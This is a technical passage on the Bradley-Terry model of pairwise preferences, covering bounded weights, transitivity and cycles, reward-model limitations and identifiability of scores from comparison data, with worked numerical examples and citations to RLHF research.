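Requiring every weight to be greater than 0 and at most 1 does not limit the probabilities. For example, weights of 1 and 0.001 give the first item a 0.999 probability of being preferred. Dividing any list of weights by its largest weight makes the list meet the requirement without changing any probability. Limiting the probabilities also requires a minimum weight above 0. Weights from 0.1 to 1 give κ = 10, as do weights from 1 to 10.

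The same interval is a severe restriction on scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, then R = 1, and no probability can exceed σ(1) = 0.731. If a developer asks people to grade responses from 0 to 1 and uses the grades as scores, the model predicts that more than a quarter of people will prefer a response graded 0 to one graded 1. The sharpness β in Gölz and colleagues' model avoids this problem. With utilities between 0 and 1, a β of 4.60 allows probabilities up to 0.99.

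Rescaling fitted scores to a fixed interval therefore changes the model. Suppose three items have scores of −3, 0 and 3. The top item beats the bottom item with probability σ(6) = 0.998, and the middle item beats the bottom item with probability σ(3) = 0.953. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 makes them 0, 0.5 and 1, and the two probabilities fall to 0.731 and 0.622. The items stay in the right order, but the predicted win rates are wrong unless the analyst multiplies the rescaled scores by 6.

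Adding the same number to every weight changes the preference probabilities, unlike adding it to every score. For example, subtracting 1 from weights of 1, 2 and 3 gives 0, 1 and 2, which lowers the probability that the lowest-weighted item beats the highest-weighted one from 1/4 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted their fitted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training an agent on them. Shifting the mean doesn't change the probabilities, but changing the standard deviation changes the gaps between rewards, so putting the adjusted rewards back into the formula would generally not reproduce the fitted probabilities.

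Their model also scores a video clip by summing the rewards at each step, so the range of scores grows with the clip's length. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the scores of two 20-step clips can differ by 20. This corresponds to a κ of about 485 million, so the limit on each step's reward barely restricts the preference probabilities.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can also cause confusion. If the largest of n weights is at most κ times the smallest, Lee and colleagues note that each normalized weight lies between 1/(nκ) and κ/n, because the average weight is 1/n, so the largest is at least 1/n and the smallest is at most 1/n. But the ratio of the two ends of this interval is κ², so computing a ratio bound from the interval gives the square of the correct bound. For the taste test, the interval runs from 0.05 to 1.20, which gives a ratio of 23 when the true ratio is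 4.8. The upper end also exceeds 1, which is impossible for weights that add up to 1.

Reward models for chatbots commonly use unbounded scores, as Lambert notes, though developers can limit the rewards in other ways.

### Loss, variance and slope

The log loss of a comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual result. Maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the total log loss. If the score range is R, each comparison's loss lies between

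ln(1 + e^(−R)) and ln(1 + e^R).

When the strongest item is compared with the weakest, the loss is exactly R larger if the weakest wins than if the strongest wins.

For κ = 9, the loss per comparison lies between 0.105 and 2.303. A model that treats every comparison as a coin flip has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Without the upper limit, a single upset could add any amount to the total loss. The lower limit keeps a bounded model from reaching zero loss, even if the item it favors wins every comparison. When scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is never below 0.313 per comparison. If the loss levels off near that value during training, the cause may be the interval rather than noise in the data.

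The variance of a comparison is also bounded. Count a win for item i as 1 and a loss as 0. The variance of the result is then p_ij(1 − p_ij), which is largest, at 1/4, when the items are equal, and smallest when they are as far apart as possible. It is therefore at least

κ / (1 + κ)².

The smallest possible variance is 0.09 for κ = 9 and 0.0099 for κ = 99. Bounding the weights therefore keeps every comparison at least slightly unpredictable. Shah and colleagues (2015) use this minimum variance in their error bounds for estimated scores. They call a limit on the scores "fundamental" because the worst-case error grows without limit if the scores can be arbitrarily far apart. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to estimate, which affects how many comparisons an analyst needs.

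The variance is also the slope of the logistic function, because the derivative of σ(x) is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The slope is never more than 1/4, so a change in the score gap changes the probability by at most a quarter as much. For example, increasing the gap by 0.4 can't raise the probability by more than 0.1. An increase from 0 to 0.4 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.599, nearly the full 0.1, but an increase from 4.2 to 4.6 raises it only from 0.985 to 0.990.

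This upper limit on the slope holds even when the weights are unbounded, but limiting the change in score gap for a given change in probability requires bounded weights. The slope is then at least κ / (1 + κ)², so the score gap changes by at most (1 + κ)² / κ times the change in probability. This factor equals κ + 2 + 1/κ, which is 4 when κ = 1, about 11 when κ = 9 and about 101 when κ = 99.

In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues trace a weakness of earlier training methods to this factor, which is close to e^R for large ranges. Two good responses can differ a lot in reward and still do almost equally well against a bad one. If their rewards are 7 and 5 and the bad response's is 0, they beat it with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.993, which are hard to tell apart. In a direct comparison, the better of the two wins with probability σ(2) = 0.88. A small error in an estimated probability can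 therefore mean a large error in the reward, unless the two responses being compared are fairly evenly matched.

### Straight-line bounds on the logistic curve

When scores are bounded, two straight lines can enclose the logistic curve, which is useful because straight lines are easier to average. Gölz and colleagues use one line with slope 1/4 and another with slope

ℓ = (σ(R) − 1/2) / R = (κ − 1) / (2R(κ + 1)).

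For any score gap d between 0 and R,

1/2 + ℓd ≤ σ(d) ≤ 1/2 + d/4.

For a gap between −R and 0, the two lines change places.

The proof uses the shape of the logistic function. To the right of zero, the function bends downward, so it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4, and above the straight line of slope ℓ that joins its values at 0 and R. To the left of zero, it bends upward, and both inequalities reverse.

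The lines are close together when the range is small and spread apart as it grows.

| R | κ | ℓ | 1/4 divided by ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.231 | 1.08 |
| 2.20 | 9 | 0.182 | 1.37 |
| 4.60 | 99 | 0.107 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.050 | 5.00 |

Gölz and colleagues need the lines because they consider people who disagree. Each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and compares items according to a personal Bradley-Terry model with R = β. Let u_i and u_j be one person's utilities for items i and j. Then

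p_ij − 1/2 ≤ β(u_i/4 − ℓu_j).

If u_i is at least u_j, the line of slope 1/4 gives an upper limit of β(u_i − u_j)/4. Utilities are never negative, so replacing 1/4 with the smaller number ℓ in front of u_j cannot lower this limit. If u_i is less than u_j, the line of slope ℓ gives an upper limit of βℓ(u_i − u_j), and replacing ℓ with 1/4 in front of u_i cannot lower it either. The upper limit β(u_i/4 − ℓu_j) therefore holds in both cases. Swapping the two items gives the matching lower limit, β(ℓu_i − u_j/4).

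Both limits are linear in the utilities, so they still hold when u_i and u_j are the average utilities in a population and p_ij is the overall rate at which its members choose i. The same is not true of the logistic function, because its average over many people depends on how their utilities vary.

Suppose item i wins at least half of its comparisons with item j across the population. The left side of the inequality is then at least zero, so u_i must be at least 4ℓ times u_j. For β = 1, i therefore has at least 92% of j's average utility. For β = 4.60, the bound guarantees only 43%, so an item can win a majority while giving people less than half as much utility on average as the item it beats. This could not happen with a single person, because the item that wins more often would always have the higher utility.

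### A floor from random answers

A modeler can also keep probabilities away from 0 and 1 without limiting the weights. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random, with both answers equally likely, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The probability of choosing clip i is then

0.05 + 0.9 σ(s_i − s_j).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time when they compare two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip therefore always lies between 0.05 and 0.95, however far apart the scores are. The floor is 5% rather than 10% because half of the random answers favor the better clip. The paper's stated reason for the assumption is that people make mistakes at a steady rate, which doesn't shrink to zero even when one clip is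 far better.

Bounding the weights with κ = 19 gives the same limits of 0.05 and 0.95, but it can't fit the chain example, where A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time. The bound would force both probabilities down to 0.81. The model with random answers fits both results exactly with weights of 289, 17 and 1. Both pairs have odds of 17 to 1, so σ = 0.944 and the predicted probability is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 0.9. The model then predicts that A would beat C 94.7% of the time, which is within the limits.

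The drawback is that the choices as a whole no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, odds multiply along a chain, so if the odds are 9 to 1 for A against B and 9 to 1 for B against C, they must be 81 to 1 for A against C. The model with random answers gives about 18 to 1.

Allowing for random answers also reduces the effect of a choice that contradicts the scores. Suppose a person picks a clip whose score is 6 lower than the other's. Under the plain formula, widening that gap to 7 would add 1.00 to the loss from this choice, so fitting pushes the two scores strongly toward each other. With a 10% chance of a random answer, widening the gap would add only 0.03, because random answering accounts for most of the probability the model assigns to the choice. This makes the scores less sensitive to careless answers.

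Allowing for random answers helps only if the assumed rate is about right. If careful annotators agree on an easy pair 99% of the time, a model with a ceiling of 0.95 can't match that rate. Maximum likelihood would keep widening the gap between the two scores, because each increase brings the probability slightly closer to 0.95.

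## How the probabilities for different pairs constrain one another

A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these probabilities can't vary independently. For any three items, two of the probabilities determine the third. The model also rules out some patterns, such as a loop in which each item usually beats the next.

### Odds multiply along a chain

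The odds of item i against item j are w_i / w_j. Bringing in a third item, k, splits this ratio in two:

w_i / w_j = (w_i / w_k) × (w_k / w_j).

So the odds of i against j are the odds of i against k times the odds of k against j. In terms of probabilities,

p_ij = p_ik p_kj / (p_ik p_kj + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj)).

Suppose people prefer lemonade to cola with probability 0.8 and cola to iced tea with probability 0.25. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 3, which multiply to 4 to 3, so people should prefer lemonade to iced tea with probability 4/7, or about 0.57.

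In the Bradley-Terry model, for any three items i, j and k, the odds of i against j, of j against k and of k against i multiply to 1. Conversely, if this product is 1 for every three items and no probability is 0 or 1, the model fits the probabilities exactly. One item can then be given a weight of 1, and the weight of each other item is its odds against that item.

The model has only n − 1 free parameters, because one of the n weights just sets the scale. Fang and colleagues contrast this with the n(n − 1)/2 numbers needed to describe every pair separately. For 100 items, the model needs 99 numbers instead of 4,950. Having fewer parameters allows the model to predict pairs that nobody has compared, but those predictions are only as accurate as the multiplication rule.

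### Strong stochastic transitivity

A weaker assumption is strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats k at least half the time and k beats j at least half the time, then i must beat j at least as often as in either of those pairs:

if p_ik ≥ 1/2 and p_kj ≥ 1/2, then p_ij ≥ max(p_ik, p_kj).

The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, because multiplying two odds that are both at least 1 gives a result at least as large as either. So does any model that applies an increasing link function to a difference of scores. But this condition only limits p_ij to a range, while the Bradley-Terry model gives it a single value.

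| p_ik | p_kj | Range under strong stochastic transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.923 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | above 0.50, up to 0.80 | 0.571 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.500 |

The link function decides where in the range the prediction falls. For the first row, Thurstone's model gives 0.935.

Some plausible patterns satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not the Bradley-Terry model. In the "noisy sorting" model, the better of two items wins with the same probability however far apart they are in the ranking. If that probability is 0.75 and the items rank A, B, C from best to worst, then A beats C 75% of the time, just as A beats B and B beats C. Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time.

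The weaker assumption makes it harder to learn about pairs that nobody has compared. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues proved in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) that under strong stochastic transitivity, even unlimited data on some pairs can leave others undetermined. In the last row of the table, for example, both i and j beat k 75% of the time, and under noisy sorting either could be the better one.

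### Small changes near certainty

When preferences are nearly unanimous, the multiplication rule can make a predicted probability sensitive to small changes in other probabilities. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies how much p_ij changes when p_ik changes slightly and p_kj stays the same.

The rate follows from the slope of the logistic function. If the score of i rises a little, p_ij rises at the rate p_ij(1 − p_ij) and p_ik rises at the rate p_ik(1 − p_ik). Dividing one by the other gives

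dp_ij / dp_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik)).

The rate at which p_ij changes with p_ik is large when p_ik is close to 0 or 1 but p_ij is not. It grows without limit if p_ik approaches 1 while p_ij stays near 0.5, which requires p_kj to also approach 0. If p_kj is fixed, the rate approaches (1 − p_kj) / p_kj as p_ik approaches 1. For p_kj = 0.02, this limit is 49.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, people prefer i to k 99% of the time and k to j 2% of the time. Two models train on these data. Both learn the second probability exactly, but one overshoots the first by 1%, giving 0.9999, and the other undershoots it by 1%, giving 0.9801. The odds of i against k are then 9,999 to 1 in one model and about 49 to 1 in the other. Multiplying by the odds of k against j, 1 to 49, gives about 204 to 1 and 1 to 1. So one model predicts that people prefer i to j with probability 0.995 and the other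 predicts 0.50. (The published paper prints 0.96 instead of 0.995, as does the 2024 preprint, but 0.995 is what its formula gives.)

The models differ by two percentage points on a pair in the training data and by almost fifty on a pair outside it. This is because i and j both nearly always beat k, so comparisons with k are weak evidence of which of the two is better.

The error in the example is larger than it looks. A probability of 0.9801 means one upset in 50 and a score gap of 3.9, while 0.9999 means one upset in 10,000 and a score gap of 9.2. If the true value is 0.99, 1,000 comparisons of i and k should produce about ten upsets, which would almost rule out 0.9999. With only 100 comparisons, there is a 37% chance of no upsets, in which case the data would fit 0.9999 better than the true value. The fragility is therefore mostly a problem for lopsided pairs with few comparisons.

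Xu and Kankanhalli also calculated how much of the range of possible probabilities produces high sensitivity. If all combinations of p_ik and p_kj between 0 and 1 are equally likely, their formula implies that the rate exceeds 1 about 35% of the time, 2 about 7% of the time and 10 about 0.3% of the time. Very high sensitivity is rare unless the data contain many near-unanimous preferences.

To see whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli created artificial data about preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the second beat the third at a rate that varied from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. The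 trained model's probability of preferring the first animal to the third went from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. But some large changes occurred where the formula doesn't predict high sensitivity, which the researchers suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or difficulties in training. The experiment shows that such models' preferences can shift abruptly, but it doesn't confirm that the formula explains when they do.

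Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers face a trade-off between representing near-unanimous preferences, which makes predictions fragile, and weakening those preferences to make the model more stable. They also suggest collecting rankings of three or more items, because the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive. However, the pair probabilities in a Plackett-Luce model of these rankings follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so predictions about pairs are just as sensitive. In practice, rankings help because they compare i and j directly.

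A weight ratio bound κ makes the second choice precise. The top of the fraction, p_ij(1 − p_ij), is never more than 1/4. The bottom, p_ik(1 − p_ik), is the variance of a comparison, which is at least κ / (1 + κ)². The rate is therefore at most

(1 + κ)² / (4κ).

The rate reaches this cap when i and j both have the largest allowed weight and k has the smallest.

| κ | Largest probability | Cap on the rate |
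|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 25.3 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 250.3 |

With κ = 99, the model that overshot could not predict more than 0.99 for i against k, so its prediction for i against j would be 0.67 instead of 0.995. This is an improvement only if the true probability for i against k is about 0.99. If it is 0.9999, the bound makes the prediction for i against j worse.

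### Loops that no weights can reproduce

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. No weights can represent this, because rock would need a larger weight than scissors, scissors a larger weight than paper, and paper a larger weight than rock. Changing the link function doesn't help, because the problem comes from giving each item a single number.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, and every pair is compared equally often. Each item then has the same number of wins, so the maximum likelihood estimate gives all three equal weights and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if people had no preferences.

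A group's majority preferences can form a loop even if each person's preferences are consistent. This is called the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the Bradley-Terry assumption is restrictive when a data set pools several people's preferences.

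Restricting the data to one person doesn't guarantee consistency either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* says cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose someone choosing between two laptops always picks the one that is better on at least two of price, weight and speed. If three laptops rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on price, B, C, A on weight and C, A, B on speed, this person will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The cycle arises in the same way as with the three voters, with attributes in place of people.

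### When rewards can match majority preferences

A loop of responses is a Condorcet cycle if a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can match the majority preferences among a finite set of responses to one prompt if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, assuming that no pair is exactly tied.

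The rock-paper-scissors argument proves one direction. For the other, if there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise we could keep moving from each response to one that beats it until we returned to an earlier response, which would form a cycle. We can give the unbeaten response the highest reward, remove it and repeat with the rest.

Here, a reward model "captures" preferences if it gives a higher reward to the response that the majority prefers, even if it doesn't predict the size of the majority. The noisy sorting example has no cycle, so a reward model can capture it in this sense, but the Bradley-Terry formula still gets its probabilities wrong.

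Checking groups of three is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how likely cycles are, assuming that every person has a strict ranking of the responses. For three responses, they randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They proved that if at least three labelers each pick a ranking of n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as n grows.

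They extended this result to labelers who draw their rankings by repeated choice with unequal weights, as long as the weights are bounded. They conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences. But rankings drawn in this way have pair probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the population that the labelers come from has no cycle. The cycles appear because a fixed number of labelers is a small sample, and a long list with bounded weights contains many near-ties whose order can be reversed in a small sample. The theorem is strong evidence that the majority votes of a few labelers, such as five, will contain cycles, but much weaker evidence that a large population's preferences do.

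### How often judgments form cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) directly measured cycles in the preferences of AI judges. Two older OpenAI models compared answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The answers came from four groups of three AI systems, and the study counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences among the three formed a cycle. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, because they tend to favor the answer in a particular position.

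GPT-4-Turbo was inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the instructions, with the highest rate when the three systems were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% in every group. Independent coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. The researchers suspect that it couldn't distinguish the answers, so its biases determined its choices. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites evidence that inconsistency is greater with smaller models and on more complex or subjective tasks.

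The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. Among 20 AI systems, no three beat each other in a cycle. A few cycles appeared when they used a single judgment per pair, with the order of the answers chosen at random. Cycles are therefore less of a problem for a leaderboard that ranks whole systems than for a reward model that ranks individual answers.

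Evidence about people is more scattered. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, cites reports of intransitive patterns in psychology experiments, starting with a 1969 study by Tversky, and in e-sports. Liu and colleagues cite one study that found cycles in real-world data, but they give no rate. Many data sets of people's preferences between chatbot responses contain only two responses per prompt, which can't form a cycle, so these data sets can't show how common cycles would be if people compared more responses.

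### Testing for cycles

With three items, the natural test is whether the odds around the triangle multiply to 1 or, equivalently, whether their logarithms sum to 0. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a test of this kind for numerical results such as winning margins. The test adds the average differences around the triangle and compares the total with its standard error.

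The same check applies to the wins and losses in Dykstra's taste test. The odds were 28 to 112 for version 1 against 2, 46 to 17 for version 2 against 3, and 39 to 15 for version 3 against 1. Their logarithms add up to 0.56, while the model predicts zero. The standard error is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of the six counts, which is 0.47. The total is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so it is no evidence against the model. Triangles that include both versions 3 and 4 can't be tested, because nobody compared those two.

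Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test all the triangles together. They split the average results into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, and check whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce. They applied the method to professional basketball and found persistent cycles among teams. They also proved that the test cannot detect any lack of fit if the compared pairs form a tree, a network without loops. A tree connecting n items has n − 1 links, and the model has n − 1 free parameters, so it can fit any win rates strictly between 0 and 1.

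A test that finds no cycles doesn't show that there are none, since there may be too little data to detect them. Toyoda therefore starts by assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails. This is the condition that if i beats k at least half the time and k beats j at least half the time, then i beats j at least half the time. Only strong enough evidence against a violation counts as support for the condition.

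Suppose each pair of three items is compared 100 times, and item 1 wins most of its comparisons with items 2 and 3, while item 2 wins most of its comparisons with item 3. The preferences would form a cycle if item 3 were actually preferred to item 1, so the test has to rule out that reversal. If the winner takes 60 of the 100 comparisons in every pair, Toyoda's test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed to rule it out at the 5% level. With 61 wins, the statistic is 4.88, which is high enough. The method requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which few real data sets have.

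Passing the test would show that the items have a consistent order, but not that their odds multiply as the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

### Why a single score can still predict well

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large data sets, including chess, tennis, Go and people's votes between AI systems on Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all eight. These rejections don't show how common cycles are, however, because the model can also fail when players improve over time or when the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

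They then compared how well several methods predicted each result before it happened. Elo gives each player a single rating and adjusts it after every game. Elo2k, a more flexible method, gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. The most flexible method keeps a separate win rate for every pair. The table shows each method's average log loss, where lower is better and always assigning each player a 50% chance scores 0.693.

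| Data | Elo | Elo2k | Separate win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the results to the amount of data. A flexible method can describe the true pattern more closely, but it has more numbers to estimate, and with few games per player the errors in those estimates outweigh the closer fit. The tennis data cover about 7,000 players with an average of 52 matches each, so most pairs never met. The flexible methods did better on the data for Hearthstone, a card game, which cover 27 competitors with thousands of games each.

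Methods that allow cycles predicted no better on the Arena data, even though those data aren't sparse, with 129 AI systems and an average of about 180 votes per pair. Any departures from the Bradley-Terry model there matter little for predicting the next vote. Good predictions don't guarantee a good ranking, though. Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can rank players inconsistently if the choice of opponents is arbitrary, even when there are no cycles.

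Xu and colleagues also found it useful to give each system a single score, even though their judge was inconsistent. When they ranked systems by win rate against one fixed opponent, the order depended on which opponent they chose. Comparing every pair of systems and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

### A model that allows cycles

One way to allow cycles is to train a network that takes two responses together as input and predicts which one people will prefer. However, ranking K responses takes roughly K² evaluations with such a network, compared with K for a reward model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this increase prohibitive.

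The general preference model, from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoids this cost by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds of i against j are

a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

Swapping the responses reverses the formula's sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score.

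When b can vary, the two numbers are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the log-odds depend on the angle between points as well as their distances from the center. If rock, scissors and paper are 120 degrees apart on a circle around the center, each beats the next with the same probability, which is 90% when the radius is 1.59. With more numbers per response, the model can represent any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

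Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four data sets they had built to contain cycles. It predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50% and 63%. No ordering of three items can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a model that gives each item a single score can get at most about 67% right if the three comparisons are equally common.

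The gains were smaller on RewardBench, a general test of reward models that was not designed around cycles. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The improvement may come from the extra numbers per response rather than the ability to represent cycles.

The researchers got mixed results when they used the preference models to train a chatbot. In one comparison with the smaller preference models, the general model raised the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 44.2% to 48.3%, but also made its answers about 20% longer. After a correction for length, the chatbot's win rate was lower with the general model, at 37.7% compared with 42.2%.

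A model that allows cycles also doesn't determine which response is best, since every response in a cycle loses to another. One proposed solution is Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no alternative beats on average.

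## What comparison data can determine about the weights

Comparison data can fail to determine the weights in two ways. Even unlimited data may fit many sets of weights equally well, in which case the weights are not identifiable. Even when the weights are identifiable, a limited data set may give no finite estimate, because the fit keeps improving as one item's score grows.

### What unlimited data would reveal

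Suppose people compare some of the pairs so often that the observed win rates equal the true probabilities. The logarithm of each compared pair's odds is then the difference between the two items' scores. An analyst can find the difference for two items that nobody has compared by adding up the differences along a chain of compared pairs. In the taste test, for example, version 1 links version 3 to version 4. The data determine every difference if a chain joins each pair of items, which means that the comparison graph, which links the items in each compared pair, is connected.

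If the graph is not connected, the data can't determine how some weights compare, such as those of chess players in two separate pools. Multiplying every weight in one pool by 100 doesn't change any probability within either pool. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, credits the statistician Maurice Kendall with the minimum requirement that the graph be connected in comparison experiments.

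*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that, for a fixed list of items, the maximum likelihood estimates approach the true scores if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every link grows without limit.

### Fixing the free constant

Even a connected graph reveals only differences, so an analyst has to choose where zero lies. The two usual conventions are to make the scores add up to zero or to set one item's score to zero. Both give the same probabilities, as these scores for the taste test show:

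| Version | Weight | Score if scores sum to zero | Score if version 1 is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.92 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.229 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.143 | −0.37 | 0.28 |

Other linear conditions also fix the constant, such as s_1 + 2s_2 = 0. Fang and colleagues give the general rule that the coefficients must not add up to zero. The condition s_1 − s_2 = 0 breaks this rule. It doesn't fix the constant, because it still holds after 5 is added to every score, and it wrongly forces two items to have equal scores.

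Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend making the scores add up to zero. They prove that this convention gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. To see why, let t_i be the estimates under this convention. Any other convention adds some amount c to all n of them, and c depends on the data. The total variance becomes

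Σ Var(t_i + c) = Σ Var(t_i) + 2 Cov(Σ t_i, c) + n Var(c).

The middle term is zero because the t_i always add up to zero. The last term can't be negative, so changing the convention can't reduce the variance.

The extra variance can be large when the item whose score is set to zero has few comparisons. In a survey that began in March 2020, 52 members of a university statistics department voted on their favorite online activities during the pandemic. They made 750 comparisons among 21 activities, but only 8 comparisons involved "Virtual Meeting". A standard software package set that activity's score to zero because it came first in the data. That score then had no uncertainty, while every other score had a very wide confidence interval. When Wu and colleagues made the scores add up to zero instead, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and most of the others were fairly narrow.

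The choice of convention does not affect how well the data distinguish any two activities, because c cancels from the difference between their scores. To judge whether people prefer one activity to another, a reader needs the standard error of that difference. Comparing the scores' separate confidence intervals can be misleading under either convention.

### Why the scale depends on the noise

Scores are not a direct measure of how much people care. If an item's score is its utility u_i multiplied by a sharpness β, then

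p_ij = σ(β(u_i − u_j)).

Doubling every utility and halving the sharpness β leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a person chooses one response over another 90% of the time, so the score gap β(u_i − u_j) is 2.20. The utilities could differ by 2.20 with β = 1, which would mean a strong preference and erratic judgment, or by 0.22 with β = 10, which would mean a weak preference and careful judgment. Someone else who makes the same choice 75% of the time has half the score gap, 1.10, but may have an equally strong preference.

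A convention can fix the units here too. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models choices with a weighted sum of several rewards, divided by a "temperature" that represents inconsistency. Multiplying the temperature and all the reward coefficients by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the method makes the coefficients add up to 1. Comparisons can then determine both the coefficients and the temperature, provided the pairs vary enough to separate the effects of the different rewards. But the temperature's units depend on the convention, so it still doesn't show how strongly one person feels compared with another.

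The score gaps inferred from comparison data depend on the assumed shape of the noise as well as its size. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and C beats D 99% of the time. The second score gap is 4.2 times the first under the Bradley-Terry model, but 3.4 times the first under Thurstone's model.

### Why perfect answers would reveal less

If people always chose the item with the higher score, their answers would reveal only the order of the items. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would produce the same answers as scores of 1, 2 and 300. With logistic noise, how often people choose the lower-scored item depends on the gap between the two scores, so unlimited answers would also reveal the size of the gaps.

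*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for reward learning. In its setting, a person compares sequences of an agent's actions, and each sequence's score is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. If the noise is logistic with a known sharpness, unlimited comparisons between sequences of any length determine the reward of every step that can occur. This leaves no free constant, because one of the sequences is empty and has a total of zero. Without noise, the same comparisons cannot distinguish a set of rewards from the same set doubled.

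Knowing only the order of the outcomes can lead to bad decisions under uncertainty. In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either a prize or −10, each with probability 0.5. A person who makes no errors prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, whatever the size of the prize. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is above 10, so these preferences don't determine which action is better. Asking the person to choose between the safe outcome and the gamble would help. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences between gambles determine the totals up to a free constant and a scale.

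The advantage of noisy answers depends on the noise taking the assumed form. If people made errors 25% of the time regardless of the gap between two weights, even unlimited data would again reveal only the order of the weights. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on both the precise structure of the noise and infinite data.

When the assumption does hold, the data may leave unknown only things that don't affect which behavior is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers a person who sees everything the agent does and whose sharpness is known. Comparisons of whole sequences then determine their totals up to a constant. This is enough to identify the best behavior, even though the comparisons may not determine how a total divides among the steps.

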